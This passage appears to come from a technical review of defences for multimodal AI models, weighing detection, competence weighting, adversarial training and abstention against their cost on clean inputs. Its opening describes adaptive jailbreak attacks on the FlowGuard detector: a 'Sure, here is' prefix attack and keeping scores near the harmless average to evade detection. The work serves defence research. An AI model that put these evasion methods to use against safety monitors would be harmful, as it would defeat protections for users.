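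Yeon and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. In the first, an attacker with full access to the model tried to keep the four numbers close to their average for harmless inputs. The AUC fell from 0.942 to as low as 0.78 before this requirement became so strict that the attack failed. That drop makes attacks considerably harder to detect, although no setting produced both a high success rate and a normal-looking score. In the second, the attacker adjusted both image and text to make the reply begin with "Sure, here is". This succeeded 86.4% of the time without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it, because agreement on the most likely first token did not make the rest of the probabilities look normal.

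FlowGuard normally checks only the first token of a reply, so an attacker could also try to make the reply begin innocently and turn harmful later. Checking three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks that the one-token check missed, but took 3.9 seconds per input instead of 1.3.

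## What the defences cost when nothing is wrong

FlowGuard wrongly flags 2.4% of harmless inputs. That is a small share, but most systems receive far more harmless inputs than attacks, so a small cost on ordinary inputs can outweigh everything a defence saves. Papers often describe a defence as preserving accuracy, which can refer to any of four measurements:

- clean accuracy
- accuracy under fault, when one modality is corrupted or attacked
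- distance from the oracle, meaning how far that score falls short of a system that knows which modality is bad
- coverage, the share of inputs that the system still answers

Yang and colleagues defended a kitchen model with odd-one-out learning. An attack on the audio lowered the defended model's accuracy from 31.4% to 22.1%, while the oracle, which does without the sound, scored 25.6%. Roughly 5.8 of the 9.3 points lost to the attack therefore came from doing without the sound, and better detection could not recover them. The other 3.5 points came from the defence's own mistakes.

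Grace-BEV and RollingQ showed no visible loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and neither did the odd-one-out defence on two of its three tasks. A defence that discards a whole modality is more likely to lose accuracy, because it will sometimes discard an intact one.

### When rejection pays

Suppose that a detector flags modalities it judges false, and the system decides from the rest. The balance depends on six quantities:

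- p, the share of inputs that attackers change
- d, the share of attacks that the detector catches
- r, the share of clean inputs on which it wrongly rejects a modality
- A, the accuracy with all inputs clean
- B, the accuracy without the rejected modality
- C, the accuracy when an attack gets through

Without the defence, average accuracy is (1 − p)A + pC. With it, average accuracy is

(1 − p)[(1 − r)A + rB] + p[dB + (1 − d)C]

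Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from the defence:

gain = p·d(B − C) − (1 − p)·r(A − B)

Every attack caught raises accuracy from C to B, and every false rejection lowers it from A to B. The two effects balance when

p/(1 − p) = r(A − B) / [d(B − C)]

Suppose a system is right 92% of the time with all its modalities, 88% with one missing and 10% under an undetected attack. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly rejects a modality on 5% of clean inputs. The right-hand side is then (0.05 × 0.04)/(0.9 × 0.78), or about 0.0028, so the defence raises overall accuracy once attackers change more than about 0.3% of inputs.

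At that threshold, about 95% of rejections are mistakes. The defence still breaks even because a mistaken rejection lowers accuracy by only 4 points, while a correct one raises it by 78. A high proportion of mistaken rejections is therefore not a good reason to give up on rejection if the modalities are highly redundant.

The threshold is higher when the rejected modality carries more complementary information. If accuracy without it is 70%, the right-hand side becomes (0.05 × 0.22)/(0.9 × 0.60), and the threshold rises to about 2%. The loss on clean inputs rises from 0.2 points to 1.1 because each false alarm now lowers accuracy by 22 points, even though the detector is no worse than before.

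The odd-one-out network's false-alarm rate was 33.2% on kitchen clips and 3.8% on driving inputs, which gives an idea of how much real tasks differ. The system used these flags only to shift weight between branches. If it had used them to reject modalities outright, the threshold, with the oracle's scores as B, would have been about 7% for the kitchen audio and 15% for the video frames. For cars it would have been below 0.2% for every modality, but that figure is rough because average precision is not a simple count of right answers.

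The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls about tenfold. But an adaptive attacker who cut the detection rate from 90% to 30% in the first example would raise the threshold from 0.3% to about 0.85%.

### Weighting by competence

Lowering a modality's weight is gentler than rejecting it, but the system needs a reason to lower it, and a faulty modality can remain confident. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose weighting each modality by its competence, which here means how closely its current inputs resemble those on which it was known to work. The calculation needs no right answers from the period of use:

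1. For each modality, train a small classifier to tell recent inputs from those of the reference period. The higher its AUC, the more the inputs have changed.
2. Subtract the AUC measured when the system was working normally. The remainder is the excess drift.
3. Make the modality's weight proportional to its confidence × e^(−β × excess drift), where β sets how strongly drift counts.

Suppose a failed text channel gives the wrong answer with 90% confidence, and a sound second channel gives the right one with 70%. A plain average gives the right answer a probability of 0.40. Weighting by confidence gives the text 56% of the weight and lowers that probability to 0.36. If the text has an excess drift of 0.4, the other channel has none and β is 5, the text's weight drops to 15% and the probability of the right answer rises to 0.61.

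Shakhovska and colleagues tested this on three systems, each with two modalities and two possible answers. One predicts whether a Reddit post about the climate will get a lot of engagement, using its text and data on its author and community. Another predicts whether readers of a wartime news channel in Kyiv will react with distress or support, using the text and behavioural signals. The third classifies the sentiment of film reviews, using the words and the combined sound and picture. To simulate an outage, they rescaled and shifted one modality's data and added noise.

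The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, so lower is better. The oracle here is the best single modality.

| System | Condition | Equal or confidence weights | Competence weights | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Clean | 22.7 | 25.4 | 23.4 |
| | Text outage | 45.0 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| | Author data outage | 33.0 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Kyiv channel | Clean | 23.3 | 22.7 | 22.1 |
| | Text outage | 48.0 | 48.2 | 34.5 |
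| | Behavioural outage | 29.3 | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| Film reviews | Clean | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| | Words outage | 51.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| | Sound and picture outage | 32.0 | 32.2 | 33.4 |

Equal weights and confidence weights share a column because their error rates matched to three decimal places in every test. They had to match, because when two channels disagree about a yes-or-no question, a plain average already sides with the more confident one, and giving that channel extra weight cannot change the answer. Shakhovska and colleagues attribute the match to degraded channels that stay confident, but this explains only why both methods fail. The experiment therefore does not test confidence weighting in systems with more modalities or more possible answers, where the weights can change the result.

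Competence weighting clearly helped in four of the six outages. But on clean Reddit data it raised the error rate by 2.7 points, to above that of the best single modality, which contradicts the paper's statement that the method does no harm in clean conditions. This may happen because people's language changes for harmless reasons, such as a new topic in the news, and the method then gives less weight to text that is still useful. In a text outage the method lowered the error rate by 14.1 points, so such an outage would have to affect about 16% of inputs before the method lowered the overall error rate.

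Competence weighting did not help when the text failed on the Kyiv channel. Shakhovska and colleagues explain that the behavioural data was also weak and drifting, and conclude that no weighting scheme could have rescued the system, which should have declined to answer. Their own oracle suggests otherwise, since a system that relied on the best single channel would have been wrong 34.5% of the time, compared with 48.2% for competence weighting.

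Measuring drift also requires a batch of recent inputs. One doctored post among thousands would hardly change the AUC, so the method is better suited to detecting a lasting outage than a single attack.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Adversarial training of the whole model needs no rejection, but it can still lower clean accuracy. The method in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* starts from an estimate of how much a small attack on each modality increases the loss:

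‖∇ₘL‖ × ‖xₘ‖ × attack strength

where xₘ stands for the features of modality m, and ∇ₘL is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with those features. The method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the gradient sizes over all modalities. The most sensitive modality contributes most to the penalty, so training reduces its sensitivity most.

The next table compares an undefended model, one trained with an existing fast form of adversarial training, and one with the penalty added. The tasks are judging sentiment in videos (CMU-MOSEI), recognising humour (UR-FUNNY) and identifying digits from images and sound (AVMNIST). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a strong ten-step attack on the features of all modalities. An attacked example counts as correct only if the model also got the clean version right.

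| Data | Undefended | Adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 77.9 / 0.0 | 79.1 / 63.8 | 78.1 / 68.6 |
| UR-FUNNY | 64.6 / 5.2 | 64.3 / 49.4 | 62.8 / 57.2 |
| AVMNIST | 69.0 / 0.1 | 67.7 / 0.4 | 62.2 / 11.1 |

The break-even attack rate varies widely between datasets. On CMU-MOSEI the full method loses no accuracy on clean inputs, so it is worth using however rare attacks are. On UR-FUNNY it improves overall accuracy once attackers change about 3% of inputs. On AVMNIST it loses 6.9 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 11.0 on attacked ones, so it helps only if attackers change more than about 39% of inputs, and even then the system is nearly always wrong when attacked.

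About half of the examples in UR-FUNNY are humorous, so a program that always gave the same answer would score around 50% under any attack. Ordinary adversarial training does no better than that, and the penalty raises the score modestly.

These attacks altered the model's internal features, which a real attacker usually cannot reach directly. When the researchers attacked the inputs instead, accuracy with the penalty ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, depending on which form of adversarial training they had combined it with. The form that scored 9.6% had kept an accuracy of 68.5% under the feature attack on CMU-MOSEI.

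The feature test can be misleading. An alternative penalty, which included the size of the features as well as the gradient, kept 75.8% under the feature attack but only 7.2% under the input attack. The feature test set the size of the attack as a fraction of the size of the features, so a model could apparently pass by shrinking its features, which also made the attack smaller.

In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that adversarially trained models of sound and vision outperformed other defences by 10.9 points when the attacker knew the model. They don't report clean accuracy for these models, so we can't calculate how common attacks must be for the training to be worthwhile.

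### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, which the break-even formula does not cover because an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Shakhovska and colleagues tested abstention on a text model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward most. The test messages came from later months than the training data. The model was wrong in 29.2% of its answers when it answered every message, and in 22.8% when it answered only the 70% of messages with the lowest estimated risk.

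The improvement looks less impressive as a count, because out of every 100 messages, abstaining avoided about 13 wrong answers but also lost about 17 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the roughly 30 unanswered messages, and it may be if a person checks them. Abstention by language models has the same problem, since a model can refuse to answer even when one good input remains.

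When combining the inputs makes a multimodal model less confident, that may be a sign that its answer is wrong. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, call this confidence degradation and define it as a fused confidence below that of at least one modality alone. On all four of their action-video datasets, it was much more common among wrong answers than right ones.

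They do not use the drop itself as an alarm. Instead, they penalise it during training:

penalty = ½[max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

Here c is the fused confidence, and c₁ and c₂ are the confidences of the two modalities. If c = 0.7, c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. Training could remove the penalty by raising the fused confidence to 0.9, but the ordinary training loss discourages that when the fused answer is wrong. The remaining option is to make the overconfident modality less confident.

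The method also creates artificial conflicts by swapping a block of features between the modalities. The more features it swaps, the more weight the training label gives to an extra "outlier" class. In use, the system abstains when its fused confidence is below a threshold.

On the HMDB51 collection, this lowered the average confidence of wrong answers from 0.80 to 0.63, while that of right answers stayed about the same (0.95 and 0.96). A confidence threshold set to keep 95% of right answers also kept 52.1% of an ordinary model's wrong answers and 42.0% of the new model's. Out of 100 clips, the new model would therefore answer about 88 and get 83 of those right, an accuracy of 94%. The ordinary model would answer 89 with 92% accuracy.

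With no abstention, accuracy over all clips rose by 0.2 to 2.8 points on all four collections when the inputs were video and motion. With video and sound, it fell from 88.1% to 86.7% on one collection. Judging by the scores, this test set probably had 218 clips, in which case the fall was three clips.

The method remains weak against high-confidence errors. On kitchen actions, 71.6% of wrong answers still passed the same kind of threshold. Liu and colleagues leave open how well the method would work against an attacker who tries to fool the failure detector. The SoundBreak attacks show that wrong answers can still have high confidence.

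### Computing time

Adversarial training adds no work once the model is in use, but it can make training very slow because new attacks must be computed as the model changes. Zhang and colleagues reduce this computation by using the similarity between neighbouring moments of a clip. They divide the clip into segments, compute a single change from a sample of the frames in each segment, and apply it to the whole segment. Sampling more frames improved the defence but took longer, and beyond a certain point the improvement was small. The gradient penalty in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* adds negligible time to each training step.

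For film reviews, the odd-one-out defence trains 12.3 million parameters and leaves 253.4 million frozen. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) also keeps its pretrained encoders frozen and describes the extra computation for its adaptive gate as minimal. Liu and colleagues' abstention method runs the model once per input, whereas the random-fragment certificates needed 100 runs.
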